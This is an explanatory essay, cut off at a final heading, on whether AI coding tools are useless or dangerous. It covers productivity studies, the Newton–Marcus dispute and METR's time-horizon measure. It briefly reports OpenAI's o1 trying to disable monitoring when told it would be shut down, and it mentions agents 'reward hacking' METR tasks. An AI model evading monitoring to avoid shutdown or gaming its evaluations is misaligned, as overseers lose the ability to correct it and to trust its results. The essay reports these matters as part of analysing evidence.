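# Are AI coding tools useless or a step towards catastrophe? The public debate and the evidence

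## The tools, the stages of software work and the ways of measuring an effect

AI coding tools are programs that write, change or test software for a developer. They run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code to predict what should come next. Most professional developers now use them. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, found that 90% used an AI coding agent at work at least weekly in May–July 2026.

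Public argument about the tools has split into two views. The dismissal view is that they are useless or bring no net gain. The catastrophe view is that AI is on course for disaster, ranging from mass job loss to human extinction, and that the coding tools' abilities are one sign of it. People on both sides quote figures that often measure different things, such as one developer's speed on one task, the number of changes a company accepts, or a model's score on a set of test problems. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know roughly what the tools do, how people make software, and where each kind of study tends to go wrong.

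### Three generations of tool

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort the tools into three generations by how much work a developer hands over. To see the difference, suppose a developer has to fix a small bug on a public library's website, which displays due dates in the wrong time zone, so some borrowers return their books a day late.

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. It came into wide use in 2022, when GitHub (2022), the main site on which developers store and share code, opened its Copilot tool to everyone on 21 June for $10 a month. To mend the library's site with autocomplete, the developer finds the faulty file, types a comment such as "convert the due date to the borrower's time zone", and sees the next few lines appear as a suggestion. She accepts them or keeps typing. Finding the fault, and deciding what to do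 about it, is still her job. (Chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived a few months later, and many developers copied code to and from them. People use chatbots for so much else that Demirer and colleagues do not treat them as a separate generation.)

Interactive agents, which write, run and edit code alongside the developer, came into wide use in 2025. A developer might type "due dates appear in the wrong time zone, find out why and fix it" into a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent searches the project, changes several files, runs the tests and tries again if one fails. The developer watches and can approve the edits or stop the agent. JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers were using Claude Code at work by mid-2026, up from 18% in January.

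With an autonomous agent, the developer assigns the task and then does something else. GitHub launched one on 19 May 2025. The developer gives it the written description of the due-date fault, as she would give it to a colleague. The agent starts a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and notifies her when a proposed fix is ready to inspect.

Wide use of autonomous agents is harder to date. In 2025, Google's DORA research programme asked developers about an "agent mode" in which AI works in the background and, as DORA's *Survey Questions* puts it, might make changes "without direct oversight". According to TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research*, 61% had never used it. GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) show that the share of proposed changes that began as an agent's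 draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to above 40% in September. Developers presumably watched the agents produce some of those drafts. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 people in April 2026, and its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended. So 2026 seems a fair date for the third generation, though the line between the generations is blurring because developers can use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex either interactively or autonomously.

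### From a complaint to a working website

The due-date fix goes through several stages before it reaches borrowers. First, someone writes up the complaint as an "issue", and the team agrees on what to change. A developer or a tool then writes the code. The developer saves the change as a commit, which has a short description and can be undone. When the work is complete, she groups her commits into a pull request to let her colleagues know that the change is ready for review. They read it, perhaps ask for alterations, and merge it into the main version of the project. Later, the team packages the merged changes as a release, with a version number and a list of what is new. Borrowers see the right date once the library installs the release.

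GitHub records most of these steps, so researchers can easily count commits, pull requests and releases, but they cannot substitute one count for another. A release may contain hundreds of commits, and a developer who doubles her commits does not necessarily double the number of changes that a borrower would notice.

The generations of tools also affect different parts of this chain. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines. Interactive agents produce code across whole files and give some help with commits and pull requests, and autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. In all three cases, people still decide what to release and do most of the review. If reviewers cannot keep up, review becomes a bottleneck, a stage that limits total output however fast the others become. The three economists set out to measure how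 much of the extra code reaches users, using records from more than 100,000 developers.

### Four kinds of study

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people, or which tasks, get the tool. Because the assignment doesn't depend on skill or workload, a difference between the two groups that is too big to be luck must come from the tool. This design gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but its usual weakness is realism. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) point out in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that earlier controlled experiments vary in how closely their tasks resemble real work, and that those where developers bring their own work tend to be small. One had 19 participants, and another, the first trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16.

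Usage records cover huge numbers of people doing their real jobs, but nobody assigns the tool to them at random. The standard way to estimate the tool's effect from these records is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among people who have not adopted it. Suppose adopters go from 10 commits a week to 15, while the others go from 10 to 12. If something other than the tool, perhaps the season, added 2 commits for everybody, the estimated effect of the tool is the remaining 3. The estimate is sound only if, without the tool, adopters' commits would have changed by the same amount as the others'.

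Comparing developers who adopt a tool with those who don't is often misleading because of a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Suppose a developer makes 10 commits in a quiet week and 20 in a busy one, and tries new tools when a big project begins. Even if a tool does nothing, her output will double in the week she adopts it. Compared with a colleague who is having a quiet month, she will appear to have gained 100% from the tool.

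Demirer and colleagues address this problem by matching each adopter with a developer who was active on the corresponding date one year earlier, so that both are in a busy spell. They use the earlier year because a developer who seems to be a non-adopter today may be using AI without leaving a public trace. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the matching removes most of the bias. The matching cannot rule out every difference between adopters and non-adopters.

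A second weakness of usage records, which may be growing, is that researchers can count only what leaves a trace. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, a 2026 paper on software collaboration, describes how some projects, receiving too many proposals from agents, now restrict pull requests or turn them off. Zed, which makes a code editor, disabled them for one of its projects, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. Such a project is missing from every new sample of pull requests, although its developers may be among the heaviest users of agents.

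Chance affects the result of even an unbiased study, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%, if the study were repeated many times. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft studied the company's engineers in early 2026. They estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or a command-line version of Copilot merged 24.0% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. (Theirs is strictly a "credible interval", which comes from a different school of statistics but serves the same purpose here.) Zero lies well outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain. The estimate was 29.4% for February (interval 17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% for March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). These intervals overlap so much that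 the drop may be noise.

An interval accounts only for chance. In the same study, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot's command-line tool and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Both intervals are only about four points wide, so chance does not explain the gap between the tools. But different engineers had access to each tool, so the gap could still come from a selection effect, which a narrow interval does not rule out.

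A survey is the quickest way to learn what developers do and think, but its results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. JetBrains found that 90% of respondents used agents weekly, while Stack Overflow, whose survey closed only weeks before JetBrains' began, found 50%. Stack Overflow's inclusion of executives, students and academics seems to explain little of the gap, because the share was only 51% among its full-stack developers (those who build both the part of a website that users see and the systems behind it). The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the few weeks between the surveys and differences in who chose to reply. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, partly to correct for respondents' familiarity with its own products. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that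 Stack Overflow's larger annual survey is open to anyone and reaches people mainly through the company's own channels. That survey's question about AI also changed in 2026, so its results from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Benchmarks test an AI without a developer involved. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as SWE-bench's collection of bugs from real projects, with an automatic check on whether the AI solved each one. It is easy to repeat, which makes it good for comparing models. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Nadi (2026) writes that benchmarks typically assume an agent works alone and in a single run, whereas developers step in and redirect it. How much this matters depends on the tool. Nadi found that 58% of 7,581 pull requests written by Copilot's agent involved no human intervention, so the assumption holds more often than not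 for that agent. It fits much less well for interactive agents, which are designed to work with a developer.

### No agreed measure of productivity

All four kinds of study can produce a figure for "productivity", but there is no agreement on what the word means. The fullest evidence of this is *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a Leipzig University review of 45 studies of AI coding assistants. It found 187 different markers of productivity or of something close to it, from lines of code to fatigue. A typical study used about five.

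Researchers measure even time, the most common category, in several ways. Some time the task and report seconds or hours. Others ask developers to estimate the saving as a percentage or rate their agreement with a statement, or they infer the effect from interviews. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that nothing changed or that she got slower, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could compare most results only by direction, better or worse, and that pooling the effect sizes was not feasible.

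Results were more often positive when studies relied on developers' perceptions (71% positive, 7% negative) than when they relied on objective measures (55% positive, 14% negative). These percentages count a tiny gain the same as a large one, and a single paper can contribute several findings, so they don't measure how much the tools help. They do suggest that the choice of measure affects the result. Of the 27 studies explicitly about productivity, 12 discussed no outside factor, such as a developer's experience, that might have shaped their results.

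Even when everyone agrees on the measure, the size of the effect can depend on how it is averaged. Demirer and colleagues imagine one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another who goes from 100 to 110. The first has gained 100% and the second 10%, an average of 55%, but their combined output rises only from 101 to 112, or 11%. (The paper gives 5%, apparently by dividing the average increase by the combined total.) Either figure could appear in a headline as the productivity gain, though the larger describes the typical person's experience and the smaller describes the total amount of work.

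Results can also depend on the age of the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured a gain at Microsoft that lasted throughout their study period of nearly four months. An earlier study of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, had found a gain that was gone by the third month. The Microsoft researchers suggest that newer tools and a difference in method may explain the contrast, but neither study establishes which does. A result applies to the tools, people and tasks studied, so the date of the tools matters more than the date of publication, which can be years later. The paper by Demirer and colleagues is from May 2026, but its autocomplete figures describe developers who took up Copilot in the second half of 2022, and its agent figures describe those who adopted agents in 2025.

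## What the dismissal view and the catastrophe view each claim

Few people state either view as a complete argument. Someone posts a screenshot of a silly bug, or a warning about extinction, and readers infer the rest. The full argument for each view has five steps. The people cited beside a step accept it or something close to it, though several of them would reject the view as a whole.

### The dismissal view in five steps

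D1. The output is often wrong. James Liu, a director of software engineering, finds the errors hard to spot because the code looks so polished, according to Slashdot's summary of a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review.

D2. Checking the output takes as much work as the tool saves. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph writes that people are "not particularly good at catching bugs" and can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. Some of the extra work falls on colleagues. *Developer survey shows trust in AI coding tools is falling* describes developers who accepted an AI's suggestions and then needed other people to fix the resulting problems.

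D3. So users are no faster. Prominent critics tend to put this more softly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, accepts that people can use AI for coding. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he says the question is "whether the constantly-extolled benefits outweigh the costs".

D4. Organisations see no gain. In the same post, Marcus points to poor results with Microsoft's Copilot and to the AI companies' lack of profits. The lack of profits doesn't show that customers see no gain, since a company can lose money selling a tool that makes money for its customers.

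D5. Reports to the contrary come from people who are selling the tools or deceiving themselves. The technology critic Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, sees "ample reason" to think people exaggerate AI's abilities "for ideological and commercial reasons". Self-deception would have to explain findings such as those of Google's DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Scientific American reports that more than 80% of them said AI had raised their productivity.

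Either D3 or D4 can be true without the other. If review is the bottleneck, every developer might write code faster while the company releases no more software, so D3 would be false and D4 true. D3 would be true and D4 false if a tool saved no time on old tasks but led people to take on useful ones they would otherwise have skipped. The claim that the tools are useless therefore requires D3, while the milder claim that they bring no net gain can be true even if D3 is false.

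### The catastrophe view in five steps

C1. The tools already do skilled work. Roland Dreier, an engineer who has contributed extensively to the Linux operating system, calls the best agents "just staggeringly good right now" in the Ars Technica article *Developers say AI coding tools work—and that's precisely what worries them* (Edwards, 2026).

C2. The tools are improving fast. Dreier described a "step-change" in the six months before January 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months (Michigan Public, 2025).

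C3. AI coding tools speed up AI research. Edwards notes that OpenAI says it uses Codex to build Codex. If better tools help to build better tools, each improvement could make the next one come faster.

C4. The resulting systems escape human control or displace most workers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The developer Tim Kellogg told Edwards that the threat to jobs begins with writing code and will move on to software architecture, then to "tiers of product management".

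C5. Safeguards come too late. Hubinger also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told KPBS (2025) that time is running out.

Mass job loss requires only the first two steps and employers willing to act on them. Extinction requires much more, because a system has to do something its makers didn't want, and they have to be unable to stop it. C3 mostly affects the timing. If AI speeds up its own development, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare, which makes C5 more likely.

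### The dispute of December 2024

In December 2024, before interactive agents were in wide use, the journalist Casey Newton published the best-known attempt to sort AI's critics, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, in his newsletter, Platformer. He wrote that critics outside the industry, who post on social networks and write newsletters, hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who build or study AI for a living believe that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second group.

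Newton pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that AI was real, along with the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year and uses ranging from catching bank scams to restoring the voice of a patient with ALS. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer as evidence that AI was dangerous. The officer had seen daily attacks on the company grow from about 100 million to 750 million in six or seven months, though the quotation doesn't give the share that involved AI. Newton also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which tried to disable monitoring in 5% of cases when testers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. He thought this was probably no reason to panic, since OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious.

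Newton then set out the sceptics' case as he understood it. Language models predict words and don't understand concepts, so they can't become superintelligent. Making them larger brings diminishing returns. These limits are permanent, and the industry will therefore probably never recoup its investment. None of these claims is about whether the tools help programmers finish sooner, so someone could accept them all and still find Claude Code worth the money. Newton mentions coding only in passing, near the end of the essay, where he suspects that many people will gladly pay $200 a month for a model that helps them "code faster".

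Newton associated the sceptics' case with Marcus, while conceding that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". He complained that Marcus and his readers kept "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus had published arithmetic problems that GPT-2 got wrong and everyday reasoning problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and by 2023 GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Marcus replied that the published examples were often in newer models' training data, and that the models still got slight variations wrong. If he was right, success on the old problems proves little, and new problems of the same kind would be a fairer test.

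Marcus replied publicly the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, writing that Newton had assumed "that if an AI is stupid (or overrated) it can't be dangerous". Marcus held that AI is obviously real, that language models are "wildly overrated", and that they are already dangerous because people use them for deepfakes, propaganda and discrimination in hiring, insurance and housing. He also agreed with Newton on more than the tone of their quarrel suggests. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to start preparing at once, because global treaties tend to take a decade. Marcus, a leading sceptic of rapid progress (C2), was therefore also worried that safeguards would come late (C5).

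Other critics objected to what the division left out. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, the technology writer Ongweso (2024) called it "at best useless" because it directs attention to product launches and away from finances, technical detail and existing harms. He argued that Newton would overlook even assassination drones if enough people used chatbots. Newton answered in a second essay and, according to Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, still thought his description was fair.

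Marcus replied again. He wrote that sceptics had never claimed progress had stopped, only that the gains since 2022 were smaller than those before. One of his examples was a new version of Google's Gemini, which scored 35.1 on one benchmark, up from 34.3. That was reasonable evidence about Gemini in December 2024, but it is weak evidence about the agents Dreier was using a little over a year later.

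### Riley's nine kinds of sceptic

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, wrote the most detailed reply. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, he described eight groups of sceptics and gave Marcus a separate entry because Marcus fits into several of them.

| Kind of sceptic | One of Riley's examples | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell | Language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and abstraction |
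| Neuroscientists and linguists | Tom McCoy | A model can produce fluent language without understanding it |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang | Art expresses something human that AI can only mimic |
| Education sceptics | Audrey Watters | Classroom technology overpromises, and AI tempts students to skip the thinking |
| Sociocultural scholars | Timnit Gebru | AI continues a long history of technology as a tool of oppression |
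| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers |
| "The Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but it won't kill everyone |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison | People should understand how the tools work and where they fail |
| Gary Marcus | – | His criticisms are scientific, economic and social at once |

Riley asked whether each of the eight groups believes that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics in the "fake and sucks" camp besides Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI. Riley counts both as neo-Luddite.

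Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, counted "at least nine different groups" of sceptics and accepted that he was one of the technical sceptics. He also uses AI, and in November 2026 he blogged about tracking down a beep with Claude's help. A year before the dispute, Willison (2023) had posted a quotation warning that calling AI useless "destroys all credibility" with people who have found it useful. This may be one reason why so few prominent critics call it useless.

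Riley is a sceptic and a friend of Marcus, and he presents the list as his own impression. The list convincingly shows the variety among well-known critics, but it can't show how many ordinary programmers think the tools are a waste of time.

### Four combinations of usefulness and danger

Newton's labels combine two questions, whether a technology works and whether it does harm. The answers can combine in four ways.

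A tool can be useful and harmless. Dreier had meant for years to rewrite a clumsy script that copied photos off his camera's memory card. He used a coding agent to build a proper program in a few hours, and this harmed nobody.

An AI coding tool can be both useful and dangerous. An agent that writes working programs for Dreier could also write them for someone trying to break into a power company's network. Newton's worry about attacks on infrastructure and the catastrophe view both concern tools that are useful and dangerous in this way.

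Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, illustrates the remaining two combinations with ShotSpotter, a company that sells microphones meant to locate gunfire for police. Had the system only failed in a laboratory, Karpf writes, it would have been a problem for the company and its investors, so it would have been useless but harmless to everyone else. Instead, police departments spent millions on a system with high error rates, and it was dangerous because they used it even though it was unreliable. In Karpf's account, they failed to solve crimes, harassed many Black people and tried to jail some of them.

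Newton's two camps cover only two of these combinations, a technology that is useful and dangerous and one that is useless and will soon go away. His critics were mostly talking about failures like ShotSpotter's. They had a good case against his labels, but their examples support his warning against taking comfort in AI's flaws.

Coding tools can fail in this way too. An agent's time zone mistake on a library's website would make some books come back late, but the same mistake in a hospital's medication schedule could kill someone. A study of speed might count the hospital's error as a success, because a developer who misses a fault finishes sooner than one who fixes it. As more developers use the tools, such faults can reach more places, whether or not the tools save time.

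### Programmers who fear the tools because they work

When Edwards asked developers on the social network Bluesky about their tools in January 2026, most who answered agreed that the tools worked, but several were unhappy about it. Darren Mart, an engineer at Microsoft since 2006, said that Claude had built about 95% of an application to his specification. His job was "abruptly pivoting from creation/construction to supervision", and he did not welcome the change. David Hagerty, who works on point-of-sale systems, expected junior jobs to become scarcer now that he could get "junior-quality code for less than minimum wage". Dreier felt secure himself but wondered how newcomers would develop judgement if nobody gave them the small tasks he had learned on.

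The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't show what most programmers think. But Mart's answers show that a person can hold parts of both arguments at once. He accepts that the tools do skilled work (C1), but he uses them only for tasks he fully understands, because otherwise he couldn't tell whether the output was misleading him (D1 and D2). None of the developers Edwards quotes mentions extinction. Their fears are about jobs (part of C4).

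One of them, Nate Hashem, an engineer at First American Financial, also offered a reason why large companies might see little benefit. He said that legal review can hold up the good tools for months, so the typical office worker is told to use AI and "given crappy AI tools". If that is common, D4 could be true of many organisations and still be poor evidence about what the best tools can do.

### Boosters and the cautious middle

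Neither of Newton's camps wants AI development to speed up, but many powerful people do. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a September guide by the news agency AFP, divides the public debate into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. It places Amodei among the doomers, though his critics call him a hypocrite because his company builds the technology he warns about. The accelerationists include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle because they talk about safety while continuing to build AI.

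The guide has no camp for people who think AI doesn't work. Accelerationists think it does, and most of them could accept that the tools do skilled work, improve quickly and speed up research (C1 to C3). They would call all three good news, but they disagree with the doomers about whether disaster follows. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with two of the best-known doomers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has spent years calling their warnings overblown.

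Boosters have sometimes borrowed an argument from the sceptics. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, declared the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people) "effectively proven wrong". The same article describes another group, usually called "AI ethics", whose members also think people overstate the speed of progress but want more regulation. So people who doubt that AI is progressing quickly can still disagree about what to do about it.

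### Do warnings of disaster help to sell AI?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims about what a technology can do but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. For instance, a warning that AI will take every programming job implies that AI can do every programming job, which is what its sellers would like employers to believe. Marx similarly argues that belief in superintelligence steers regulation in directions that suit the industry, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promoted the idea for this reason when lawmakers took an interest after ChatGPT's release.

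The charge came up again in September 2026, when Hubinger posted his odds of extinction weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Many people took the post for a blunder or "fear marketing". Axios replied that influential figures had been saying the same for years. Hinton, who no longer works at Google, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. eNCA's guide adds Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist further outside the industry. He has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, so a share sale in 2026 is unlikely to explain his warnings.

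Fear of AI also may not help companies sell it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who opposes regulation, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. If Sacks is right, the warnings are driving customers away. Other boosters say that the doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, a different commercial motive from the one Vinsel's argument suggests.

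A motive is a reason to check a claim but can't show that it is false. This also applies to D5, the dismissal view's charge against sellers. Vinsel's point matters most for C1 and C2, because much of the talk about how good the tools are, including Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, comes from companies that sell them. Researchers with nothing to sell can check those claims by timing developers at work.

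### Which steps productivity evidence can test

Productivity studies can test five of the ten steps directly. A trial that times each task until the code has passed review includes the time spent checking, so it tests D2 and D3 together. Company records of releases, costs and revenue test D4. The same trials also test C1, and repeating them with newer tools would test C2. They test C3 only in part, because faster coding speeds up AI research only to the extent that coding limits its pace.

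Counts of bugs and failed tests are better evidence for judging step D1 of the dismissal view than any measure of time. Step D5 explains why people report gains, so it matters less once independent studies have measured the gains themselves.

Productivity evidence is of very little use in judging C4 and C5. Hubinger's odds concern systems that don't exist yet and whether people will be able to control them, and an hour saved on a bug fix is hardly evidence about either. Even the effect on jobs is hard to predict from productivity. If programmers become twice as fast, employers might keep half of them, or software might become so cheap that customers order three times as much and employers need more programmers. Whether safeguards arrive in time depends on safety research and politics.

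The evidence therefore tests the two views unequally. If good trials of the best tools kept finding no gain for years, C1 and C2 would be less plausible, which would strengthen both the dismissal view and the case for calm. Large gains would refute the claim that the tools are useless, but the case for catastrophe would still depend on C4 and C5. An accelerationist could cite the same gains as a reason to build faster.

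## What the tools can do in tests, and how far tests predict real work

An AI can do a task if it can finish it unaided to a stated standard, which is separate from whether it helps a person. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a library's due dates for everyone except borrowers who never set a time zone. It has failed by the standard "every borrower sees the right date", but a developer who spots the gap can add one line and still finish early. Another agent might fix the bug perfectly, but the developer might spend so long checking the fix that she would have been quicker alone.

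Tests of ability are relevant to the claims that the tools' output is often wrong (D1), that they already do skilled work (C1) and that they are improving fast (C2). The best-known test, METR's, produced a chart that both sides cite.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark isn't comparable to 60% on another, because the problems differ in difficulty. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which has four steps.

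1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.
2. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
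3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the marks without doing the job.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, then

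chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours. The agent then has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one, so its 80% horizon is only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR gave GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

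### From four minutes to a work week

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon was 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

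METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

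Progress has surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). A work week is about 40 hours, so progress has been near the top of her range, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

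In the update, the times people would need for the longest tasks are estimated, not measured. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The models also did badly at some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

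Other measures of progress show a similar divide. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and companies can train a model on the result. The fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. C2 is therefore well supported for work that a computer can check, but much less so for other work.

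### Objections to the METR graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, is the fullest attack on METR's measure. He writes about the original 170 tasks and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved".

Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer marks them, nobody else is involved, the environment doesn't change while the agent works, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The models in that analysis date from March 2025 or earlier, so the 30% figure is no guide to current ability. But METR still warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when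 people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. He could not determine exactly how many of these tasks METR used for the graph.

Witkin is most scathing about METR's measurements of how long the tasks took people. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that about three people completed each task. METR also paid them by the hour, which he thinks encouraged them to work slowly. But the fastest person on each task earned a bonus of the full hourly rate times the average time, or four hours' pay on a task that averaged four hours, which weakens this last point.

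A better objection is that the time a task takes depends on how well someone knows the code. When METR tried some problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a "work week" is between about two and eight hours for someone who knows the project. METR replies that its horizons are based on the time a newcomer would need, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a reader who sees only the graph could easily take it to mean an expert's week.

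Defenders of the graph reply that its trend matters more than its level. If every human completion time were ten times too long, the true horizon would be about 3.3 doublings behind the published one, a delay of about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the real trend slower.

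In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including the uncertainty from the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, though Witkin had expected that uncertainty to be enormous. Part of his worry about uneven errors still stands, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and we can't tell from the public data whether it did.

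Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked on the graph, but this doesn't explain away the more recent gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

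Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The small number of tasks doesn't seem to have distorted the estimates much. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. The training is a bigger problem, because a model can improve at these skills faster than at the rest of a programmer's job.

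One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict where its trend will not hold. Tests on real work are the obvious place to look for such failures.

### Tests on real work

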